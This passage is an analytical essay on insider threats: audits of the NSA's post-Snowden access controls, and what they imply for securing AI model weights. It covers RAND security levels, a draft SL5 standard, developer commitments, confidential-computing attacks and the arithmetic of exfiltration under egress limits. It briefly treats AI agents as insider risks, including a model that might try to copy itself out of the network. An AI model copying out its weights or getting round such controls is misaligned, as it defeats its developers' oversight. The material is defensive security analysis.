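Congress ordered an outside check in the classified annex to the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2016. The Department of Defense Inspector General did the check from January to July 2016 and reported on August 29. His auditors examined seven of the 40 measures, the ones they considered most important for controlling privileged access. They visited NSA headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University.

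The auditors read policies and logs, interviewed managers and privileged users, and tried to get into server racks themselves. They did not choose the sites or measures at random, so the results do not show how well the agency carried out all 40 measures or how secure its other sites were, including Hawaii, which the auditors did not visit.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Carried out, with levels of access based on a person's tasks |
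| Count of administrators | Carried out |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly carried out |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly carried out, but not for all high-risk users |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively carried out |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effectively carried out |
| Technology to oversee privileged users | Not fully carried out |

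At the Texas, Utah and North Carolina sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the data centres. Someone at an open rack can remove a drive or attach a device without going through the network's access controls. The NSA also had no guidance on managing the keys. About two years earlier, Anderson had described a system in which a colleague would issue the key to each rack. The auditors also judged that the NSA did not supervise people closely enough once they were inside, and a two-person rule at the door helps only if the second person stays and watches. The NSA had a partial excuse at the North Carolina laboratory, where it was a tenant, but it controlled the other two sites.

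The NSA had started with its highest-risk administrators when it introduced two-stage authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Officials admitted they had used no formal process to decide whom to include.

Marcy Wheeler, whom Schneier quoted in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, drew attention to the two measures meant to reduce the number of people with access like Snowden's. The auditors found the worst record-keeping on these measures.

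Before Secure the Net, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. The number it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in June 2013 came from a manually kept spreadsheet that officials could no longer produce. Between July and September, the agency took privileged access away from a group of users and made them apply by email to get it back. A senior official said the agency had chosen the group arbitrarily. Other privileged users kept their access without reapplying. The NSA reported the reduction complete in July 2013, when the applications were only starting. From then until May 2016, the number of privileged users rose consistently.

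Data transfer agents were the workers authorized to move data to or from a system on removable media. The NSA also kept its list of them by hand, and the list became corrupted in the months before the leaks. The agency therefore had no reliable record of who was allowed to use removable media at about the time Snowden was carrying files out. The Department of Defense Inspector General gave no cause for the corruption in the released text and did not connect it with Snowden.

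In 2013, Alexander said that the NSA was considering giving fewer employees thumb drive privileges, according to Defense Daily's *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair*. In January 2014, the agency made everyone who wanted to be a transfer agent apply. Fewer people applied than officials had estimated, so they counted the difference as a reduction and closed the measure that March. If their estimate was too high, they would have reported a reduction even if the number of agents had not fallen. The number of approved agents rose over the next 12 months.

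The measure's stated aim was to reduce the number of transfer agents, but the increase alone does not prove that security got worse. An NSA official told the auditors that the new process was meant to identify and vet every agent, and 800 vetted agents may be safer than 700 unknown ones. The agency's work may also have required more agents. The auditors recommended that the NSA make sure its approvers used a consistent process based on mission needs. Without one, it's hard to know whether the additional agents needed the access.

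The auditors concluded that the measures "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the insider threat, and they blamed the lack of a strategy. Officials had chosen measures in working groups without documenting the discussions, and they sometimes wrote the internal report on a measure after declaring it complete. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after it had started. The released text shows that the NSA had reported at least four of the seven measures complete, but the auditors accepted only two of those, the new administration model and the count of administrators. The NSA's claim to have completed 34 of 40 measures therefore deserves some caution.

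### The NSA's reply

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, called the agency's progress "a good news story" and agreed with all the recommendations. He objected to a sentence that quoted an official as saying the NSA had cared more about acting than about assessing specific risks. He wanted wording that reflected the urgency of the summer of 2013, when the agency had to take a tactical and reactive approach. The auditors agreed that the approach had been reactive but kept the sentence.

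Smithberger also argued that no tactic or plan can remove all risk, that the June 2015 deadline had not been feasible, and that the NSA relied on several layers of defence. The auditors accepted that some insider risk would always remain, but answered that the agency could still have done more to reduce it.

Urgency is a good explanation for the NSA's actions in the first few months. The agency had just lost a huge number of documents and did not know whether anyone else was copying files, so it could reasonably take access away first and plan later. Urgency is a much weaker explanation for the failures to compile a reliable list of privileged users and lock the racks in 2014 and 2015, when officials had time to do both. The impossibility of removing all risk does not explain those failures either, because neither task required perfect security.

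Although he said he agreed, his plan for extending two-stage authentication left out some system and network administrators, and he did not commit to automated monitoring of everyone with privileged access. The auditors asked him to respond again.

### The audit of December 2017

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017). The NSA had launched a second programme, Secure the Enterprise, in the summer of 2015. The government blacked out most of the findings but released many of the recommendations and much of the agency's reply. The auditors tested a sample of devices at several sites, apparently including Hawaii.

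More than four years after Snowden left, auditors recommended that the NSA identify every desktop computer on its network and decide how to deal with those that had no user activity monitoring. They also recommended regular tests to confirm that the monitoring tool was installed and sending reports. These recommendations are relevant to Snowden's case because he got the files out through a desktop workstation. The released text does not give the number of unmonitored computers, so there may have been only a few.

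The NSA replied that it had built a tool to find computers that lacked monitoring. It tried the tool in August 2017 and put it into regular use that September, with weekly notices about computers that needed fixing.

The auditors also recommended more inspections of people at the most sensitive locations and where transfer agents worked. They found that the agency was doing fewer of one type of random inspection than before Secure the Enterprise. The NSA replied that it had increased another type, so that exit inspections had risen overall between June 2014 and May 2017. That is a fair correction, but the added inspections were done without metal detectors, so how much they would help against memory cards depends on how thoroughly the guards searched.

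Another recommendation was that the NSA check whether the measures it had reported as complete were enough to meet their goals. The problem from 2016 had evidently persisted. In a letter dated November 22, 2017, NSA director Admiral Michael Rogers acknowledged that the agency had lacked a comprehensive strategy with clear priorities, had not fully carried out its plans, and had not set up an adequate system of physical inspections.

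According to the reply, until August 2016 the chief information officer directly managed only the agency's general office systems and its large mission systems, while other directorates ran many of their own networks. This would have made it hard to count all the administrators or install the same monitoring everywhere. The NSA had since put one directorate in charge of all its networks and was using checklists and separate verifiers to confirm that each measure was in place.

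One of the NSA's stated goals was to prevent administrators from acting unobserved or hiding evidence of what they had done. It expected to finish the improvements in the third quarter of fiscal year 2018 (April to June 2018). The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General was not satisfied with some of the agency's answers. It listed eight of its ten recommendations as unresolved, including those on unmonitored computers and inspections, although the NSA had agreed to every one.

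### Inspector general reports from 2018 to 2026

The NSA's inspector general continued to find problems after the target date. In July 2018, the office reported "many instances of non-compliance" with rules for protecting networks and data, including staff using flash drives that nobody had scanned for viruses, according to The Hill's *NSA watchdog finds ‘many issues of non-compliance’ in agency’s data handling*. The office considered none of the violations serious enough to report immediately to the director or Congress.

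A year later, Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA still had not properly protected its data centres and equipment rooms with two-person access controls, although Alexander had said in 2013 that server rooms already had such controls. Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, described the same failings and noted that the NSA had not yet acted on earlier recommendations about removable media.

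The wording in 2022 was almost the same as in 2019, so the inspector general may have been repeating old, open findings rather than reporting on new inspections. An open recommendation can also be partly complete. Even so, the NSA had not fully met a basic requirement of Secure the Net more than eight years after announcing it. Scanning for viruses protects a network from what a drive brings in but does little to stop someone from taking files out.

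Toxen had recommended regular outside audits, with the results reported to top management. In 2025, an accounting firm tested the NSA's information security under a government-wide federal law. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), the firm made 13 findings and attributed them to managers who applied security policies inconsistently. As of May 31, 2025, the NSA's programme scored below 4 out of 5, the minimum to count as effective. The audit covered the agency's whole security programme, so the low score does not show that controls on administrators or removable media were among the problems.

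The NSA Office of the Inspector General publishes only unclassified versions of these reports. It released the unclassified *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* on May 29, 2026. The public versions can be very brief about individual sites. In the 2025 report, the office disclosed that it had taken part in a joint inspection of NSA Hawaii, but it did not publish the findings.

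## 2024 to 2026: rules for people who can reach AI model weights

Like the NSA, AI companies have to give some staff access to the material they are protecting. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Some staff must maintain the servers that hold the weights, and many researchers need to use the weights in their work. Since 2024, security researchers, AI developers and lawmakers have written rules for people with this access. Many of the rules resemble Secure the Net measures, including requiring a second person for sensitive actions and reducing the number of people with access.

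### RAND's five security levels

Much of this work starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people from leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. The report lists 38 ways of stealing weights, sorts attackers into five groups by their resources, and defines a security level (SL) for each group. To reach a level, a company must also meet the requirements of all the levels below it.

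| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not covered |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not covered |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies | Covered, including disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Covered, with a stricter insider programme and occasional integrity tests |
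| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Covered, with supervised access for everyone |

A company at SL2 encrypts its weights, guards its data centres and enforces strong passwords, but may have little protection against its own administrators. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The experts disagreed about many things, including whether anyone could seriously hinder the most capable states, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger.

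SL3 covers both insiders and criminal hackers because defending against either takes a similar investment, but the measures overlap only partly. Limiting what an employee can copy also restricts a hacker who has taken over the employee's account, whereas vetting staff does not protect against hackers.

RAND offered the levels as benchmarks for planning, not as a complete standard. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

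### Fewer copies, fewer people, narrower interfaces

RAND first advises developers to limit the number of copies of their weights, because one forgotten copy with weaker protection can make the rest of the security pointless. From SL2 upwards, a developer should keep its weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices, and gather the copies on a small number of monitored systems.

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops but would probably do this less in future. The speaker did not say which developers did this, but keeping a copy on a laptop would fail even SL2.

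RAND's more controversial advice was to cut the number of people with authorized access, which it treats as critical at SL3. Some of its experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut that number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Better interfaces could ease this dispute, because most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the full set of weights. For example, a researcher can have a program run the model on test questions and return the answers, without offering any way to copy the weights. RAND recommended keeping such programs simple and using as little outside code in them as possible, since every extra feature could introduce a flaw. These interfaces let many people work with a model while few have direct access to its weights, though someone still needs that access to maintain the interface and its servers.

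Emergency access was a particular worry. Experts told RAND that even heavily protected systems may give certain people "break glass" access, such as a full set of encryption keys, for administration, legal compliance or emergencies. This access bypasses many of the other defences, and some of the departments that hold it have little technical expertise. At SL5, RAND recommends allowing no alternative way to recover a key. The drawback is that a company that lost a key would also lose whatever it had encrypted with it.

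For people who keep their access, SL3 includes approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, staff who review those actions, automatic detection of unusual activity, and an insider threat programme. At SL4, hardware protects the monitoring logs, so their integrity no longer depends on software an administrator may control. SL5 adds a completely isolated network and protection equivalent to the US rules for Top Secret compartmented information, the category for which Snowden held a clearance.

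### Limits on outgoing data

At SL4, RAND included hardware-enforced egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a network in a given time. Its experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to that work.

Both sides could be partly right. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second. Copying all the weights would take about 23 days, even if nothing else used the connection. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 231 days. If each token (a word or part of a word) takes about four bytes, the lower cap still allows 25,000 tokens per second. That is plenty for a research team, but a public service with 100 million daily users could send each person only about 22 tokens per day. The cap is therefore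 much easier to apply to a model that a company uses internally than to one it sells. It also works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to make RAND's highest security level, SL5, practical for companies to build. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, data centre operators, chip makers and national security officials. The first draft of its standard is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The contributors they thank include security chiefs or their deputies from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity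 director of the NSA, who do not necessarily endorse the draft.

Under the draft, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only tested and cryptographically signed software could run there, and nobody would be allowed to write and run code interactively. This would prevent an administrator from starting an unapproved download program or writing a quick script in an enclave, the way Snowden did on the NSA's networks.

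Thiergart and colleagues sort all jobs at an AI developer into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the model weights. Under their scheme, everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

| Sensitivity level | Main requirements |
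|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Non-disclosure agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| 3 | Also reporting of foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, and acceptance of the two-person rule |
| 5 | Also intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company |

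Two-person control applies to both the rooms and the computers. Only people at level 5 may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including level 4 staff and outside suppliers, needs a level 5 escort, who logs what they do. On the computers, each company decides which commands need two approvals, and for operations on the weights, one of the two approvers must be a level 5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues want software to enforce this, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. This makes it hard to skip the second approval, but the second person can still approve a command without reviewing it.

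The draft also includes a physical cap on the data leaving each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say this should prevent theft of the weights even if nobody detects the attempt. To stay under the cap, a company could process a model's answers inside the enclave and send out only the necessary parts. Transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media. People would then be needed to carry drives again, which makes control of the encryption keys very important. Bob Toxen's plan for the NSA, in which the person carrying a drive could not decrypt it, would suit these transfers well.

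The draft gives no figure for the cap, which has to depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out foreign agents, and suggest that it may need the government's help. Government help might well improve the screening, but Snowden had passed the government's own. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the draft doesn't settle how much that certificate would be worth. The NSA declared measures complete that auditors later found unfinished, which is a good reason to want an outside check.

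In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. RAND has since turned to the harder problem of protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways of obtaining them and defines another set of five levels. Know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation, which an egress limit sized to protect terabytes of weights does little to prevent.

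Neither the 2024 report nor the SL5 draft starts from the public record of Snowden's methods. RAND mentions "the Snowden disclosures" in its list of attack methods, but only for what they revealed about the NSA's efforts to weaken other people's security products. Thiergart and colleagues list 30 references, none of them about the case, though they reproduce a passage from the US standards agency NIST that cites Executive Order 13587, the 2011 order on the security of classified information.

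### What the developers have promised

Developers' safety frameworks consist largely of conditional promises. The company promises to protect a model to a specified standard if the model becomes capable enough to be dangerous in a specified way. Such a promise does not mean that a control is already running.

In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 Standard, a set of protections for models that could do serious harm, Anthropic listed security enhancements that included egress bandwidth controls, two-party authorization, controls on the software that staff computers can run, and a formal process for changing systems. Anthropic aimed these measures at non-state attackers and presented them as an initial implementation that it expected to be imperfect and to need improvement.

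On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to narrow the range of insiders the standard had to stop. The amendment excluded both "sophisticated insiders" and insiders compromised by a state. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor.

The change mattered for administrators. The policy still covered employees in general, but it defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had or could request access to systems that process model weights, regardless of skill. The standard therefore did not cover an administrator of those systems, even one who used the simplest methods. Snowden would have counted as a sophisticated insider in an equivalent job.

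The exclusion means that Anthropic did not promise its controls would be enough against such people. Two-party authorization and egress controls can still stop an administrator, just as they can stop anyone else. Admitting this limit openly is better than implying a protection that the company can't deliver, but the promise still leaves out the people best placed to take the weights. Anthropic has since moved to a third version of the policy, so this wording shows its position in 2025, which may have changed.

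OpenAI sets out its commitments in two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, including the duty to protect its models from cyberattack. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks and included internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

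OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical" capability. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to add safeguards during development if a model reaches Critical. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls, but the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capability.

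That gap became important in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company introduced emergency safeguards and paused its largest training run of one kind. It was still unclear in August whether the next version of the framework would make the safeguards permanent, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Until it does, OpenAI has not promised to keep them.

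In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, Google similarly identifies levels of capability that could pose severe risks without further protection, and commits to preparing the protections in advance. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, says it applies security measures before a model reaches those levels, as part of its normal development.

The new version introduced a stricter standard called "Security Level 2+". The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed it but criticised the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. If the name follows RAND's scale, whether the standard covers administrators depends on what the plus sign adds, because RAND's scale covers insiders only at levels above SL2. A company could add protection against outside hackers alone and still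 call the result 2+.

### The EU code and California's SB 53

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most specific official measures on insiders. It is for developers of models that can do many different tasks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on its safety and security chapter. A developer that follows the code has to specify which attackers, including insiders, its security is meant to stop.

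ASIS International, an association of security professionals, has summarised the insider measures. The developer runs background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably obtain that access. It also checks people with access to the systems that manage the weights, which would include many administrators who never open the weights themselves. It trains staff to recognise and report insider threats, and uses isolated environments called sandboxes. Only people who need to be there may enter its data centres, which it regularly inspects for unauthorised people and devices.

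Including contractors is sensible because most of the NSA's administrators in 2013 worked for contractors. Background checks are the weakest of these measures against someone like Snowden, because they can miss a person who has a good record and changes his mind later. Controls on what he can do once inside matter more. An example framework based on the code, from the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), includes encryption of the weights and limits on unmonitored internal access to them. A developer can skip these protections for a model that is weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download, since there would be little reason to steal it.

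The code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties themselves are mandatory and took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on disclosure. Large developers have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to the California Legislature. The framework has to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts it. An administrator who copied weights without permission would be an internal party. On this point, though, developers have to describe their own practices, whereas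 the EU code names particular measures such as background checks.

Lawmakers also softened the bill before it passed. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so someone employed by an outside company, as Snowden was, would not be protected. Another change narrowed certain categories of safety incident to those that cause harm. That would be a serious weakness if it applied to stolen weights, because a thief can copy them long before anyone gets hurt.

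### AI agents with administrator credentials

An administrator may now also be an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat advanced models as possible insider risks. He does not assume that the models are malicious, but argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Companies already manage such actors by establishing who each one is, limiting its privileges, logging what it does and containing it. Nadella wants these controls to sit outside the model, so that it can't change its own permissions or be the only source of evidence about its own actions. He also wants an authorized person to be able to stop it in the middle of a task.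 In Sydney that November he added that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, according to Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*. A separate identity is especially important for administration, because an agent that uses an employee's log-on confuses the records in the same way as a borrowed certificate. Nadella's advice is sound, although it also suits a company that sells software for managing identities and permissions. He was writing about businesses that use AI in general, not about the storage of weights, and he does not mention Snowden. Thiergart and colleagues apply the idea to weights, and class a model that might try to copy itself out of the network as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specifically for this threat, but they expect many of the defences against foreign states to help.

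## What the Hawaii case implies for storing model weights

Any lesson from the Hawaii case for storing model weights is an inference, because Snowden took documents and AI companies publish little about what their own administrators can do. Each step of the case has some counterpart at an AI company, but the companies have a better way to deal with the first step, the broad right to read files, than the NSA had.

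### Files for people and files for machines

A company can withhold readable copies of model weights from its administrators and most of its staff, which the NSA could not do with intelligence reports because analysts had to read them. The NSA's documents were also numerous, small and scattered over many servers, whereas weights are a few very large files of numbers. People learn little by opening these files, and in normal use only the machines that train, run or study the model have to read them.

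A partial theft of model weights is also worth much less than a partial theft of documents. One NSA document could make a news story, and the House Intelligence Committee thought it likely that even Snowden did not know everything in the 1.5 million documents he removed. If he had been stopped halfway, he would still have had hundreds of thousands of them. A thief with a tenth of a weights file has almost nothing he can run, so stopping him halfway protects most of the weights' value.

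### Reading rights and separately held keys

An administrator can back up, move or restore an encrypted file without being able to read it. If a separate service holds the key, and other people run that service, an administrator who copies the encrypted weights cannot read them. This works only if the administrator has no control over the key service, and as with Toxen's plan for the NSA, that separation is hard to maintain in a small team.

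Encrypted storage does not protect weights in use, because a server has to decrypt them to run the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that the weights then sit unencrypted in the machine's memory and on the links between its chips. Anyone with enough privilege on the machine can read them there.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with hardware that protects data while a program uses it. It could protect weights as follows.

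1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form, and the key service keeps the key.
2. A server starts a virtual machine in memory that the processor encrypts. The server's own operating system never has the keys to that memory.
3. The processor and the AI chip each sign a record of their state, including the software the virtual machine started with. This step is called attestation.
4. The key service checks the records against a list of approved software and releases the key only if they match.
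5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and runs the model.

An administrator can still restart the server or shut it down, but should not be able to read the weights. Snowden's privileged access would have let him read much less under such a system.

Allowing only approved software to run, however, gives a lot of power to whoever controls the list. A program that copied out the weights would pass every check if someone had approved it, so the list needs two-person control at least as much as the server room does. Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler risk in their draft security standard, which is that someone could get data out by combining several operations that are each permitted. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

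### What confidential computing costs, and where it fails

The loss of speed is small for some uses. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with the protection on and off on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. When running a model, the protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent if they configured the software well, and by 30 to 40 per cent if they configured it badly. It reduced training throughput on all eight chips by 10 to 13 per cent.

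Most of the avoidable slowdown came from sending commands to the chip over an encrypted channel, where each command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, the protected machine took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. Bundling the commands reduced that to 1.04 times. Bundling does not remove the slowdown in training, which came from encrypting the traffic between chips.

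On NVIDIA's older H100 chip, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured performance losses of 4 to 8 per cent in *Confidential LLM Inference*, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5 to 20.2 per cent when many requests arrived at once. A company serving a model could probably accept even the higher losses to keep administrators away from the weights.

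Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection works, but this is less certain than its price. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a small device between a memory module and its slot. Both work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. A third attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. It requires control of the server as well as a device on its memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

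*TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres better resist attacks like DDRop. Guarding helps much less against administrators than against outsiders, because a person who maintains servers may have both the control and the physical access that DDRop needs. Unlocked racks, like those auditors found at NSA sites in 2016, would make that access much easier. Thiergart and colleagues add that chip makers exclude physical attacks from what their products are supposed to withstand.

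Some of the weaknesses are not physical. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Confidential computing would probably have stopped someone using Snowden's methods, which took no advanced skill. It is weaker against a skilled administrator who can open the machine.

### Bulk copying that looks like normal work

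Copying that looks like normal work is probably an even bigger problem for a company that serves a model to the public than it was for the NSA, because every new server has to load a full copy of the weights. If servers loaded the weights 1,000 times a day (an invented figure), one stolen copy would raise the daily total by 0.1 per cent, too little to trigger an alarm based on volume.

A copy's destination is a better clue. Legitimate copies of the weights go to a known set of machines, so software can raise an alert or refuse the transfer when weights are about to reach any other machine. The NSA would have found it hard to write such a rule for documents that people read at desks all over the agency. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) makes the related point that the servers that run the model behave predictably, because they do one narrow job, turning requests into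 answers in a consistent format.

Weights are harder to keep track of during research, because training runs save copies at intervals and researchers alter them, test them and forget about them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends finding and fixing improper storage, as well as using the kind of narrow interface that RAND favours. Researchers copy weights so often that one who was stealing them might look as ordinary as Snowden did.

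### Borrowed credentials

Borrowing a colleague's log-on would work in much the same way against stored model weights, except that the log-on alone would not be enough to decrypt them if the key service releases keys only to approved machines. An insider would then want to borrow the log-on of someone who can approve new software or change the rules for releasing keys.

A second approver is again a weak point, since a busy engineer may approve a request as readily as one of Snowden's colleagues typed a password for him. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation might also make engineers less likely to approve requests as favours to friends.

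*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends strong identity checks for privileged users and rapid withdrawal of access. Rapid withdrawal would have helped in Hawaii, where Snowden could still use his old workstation weeks after he left Dell.

### Egress limits and portable drives

An egress limit works whatever method the thief uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

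A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it is that number of bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |
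| 0.3 megabits per second | About 309 days |

These times are for a thief who has the whole connection to himself. In practice he would have to share it with legitimate traffic, so the transfer would take longer. But he could shorten it by compressing the weights. If he could halve the file and still have a useful model, the 93 days would become about 46.

Ninety-three days is a long time for a hacker who expects discovery at any moment, but less so for an employee. Snowden's mass downloads began 307 days before he asked for leave. To keep a terabyte from leaving in that time, the limit on outgoing data would have to be about 0.3 megabits per second. A looser limit can still work if someone investigates unusual traffic during those months. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes making such traffic easier to spot by letting a message leave the server only in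 reply to an incoming request.

The same limit would have done little to protect the NSA's documents. If they averaged 200 kilobytes, all 1.5 million could have been sent out in 307 days at about 0.09 megabits per second, and the documents sent on the first day would already have been a leak.

But Snowden copied his files onto memory cards instead of sending them over a network. Copying to one of those cards took up to eight hours. A terabyte now fits on one portable drive and takes about 33 minutes to copy at 500 megabytes per second, a speed many solid-state drives can reach. Limiting the network connection doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so that protection has to come from encryption, disabled ports, searches and a second person in the room.

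Under the SL5 draft, staff would carry larger transfers on encrypted drives, so a company would also need a reliable list of who is allowed to carry them, which the NSA lacked.

### A site with weaker protection

Serving a model from several data centres means keeping a copy of the weights in each, and some of those data centres may belong to cloud companies. An AI company that opens new ones in a hurry could easily leave a security gap like the missing monitoring software in Hawaii.

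Attestation makes it possible to refuse the data to a machine that does not meet the standard, which the NSA apparently could not do in Hawaii. If the approved software includes the monitoring tool, a server without it never gets the key. By contrast, the NSA was still looking for unmonitored desktop computers in 2017.

The check establishes what software a machine runs, but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attacks that silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attacks. A key service with the same flaw might send its key to the wrong machine, although the reported cases concerned users' data, not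 weights.

### What tight controls cost researchers

Controls that barely slow a public service can slow research a good deal. If the 10 to 13 per cent loss held for large training runs, a 100-day run would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer. Asad and Grunseid measured only one server, so the loss across thousands of chips could be quite different.

Some drawbacks do not appear in such figures. Confidential computing disables the tools engineers use to see where a program spends its time on the chip, because those tools could leak protected data. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding next to the weights, so researchers can't try even a small change until the code has passed testing and been signed. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limits may make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate that sites might instead exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

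They try to limit the damage by allowing quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments away from the weights. This would work better for testing new training code on a small model than for studying the main model's internals.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was primarily to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to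 address security* (2026) reported that he might extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Such competition gives every company a reason to put off controls that slow its researchers.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft by an employee of an AI developer looks different from Snowden's. From May 2022 to April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology to his personal Google cloud account, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he had founded a company in China.

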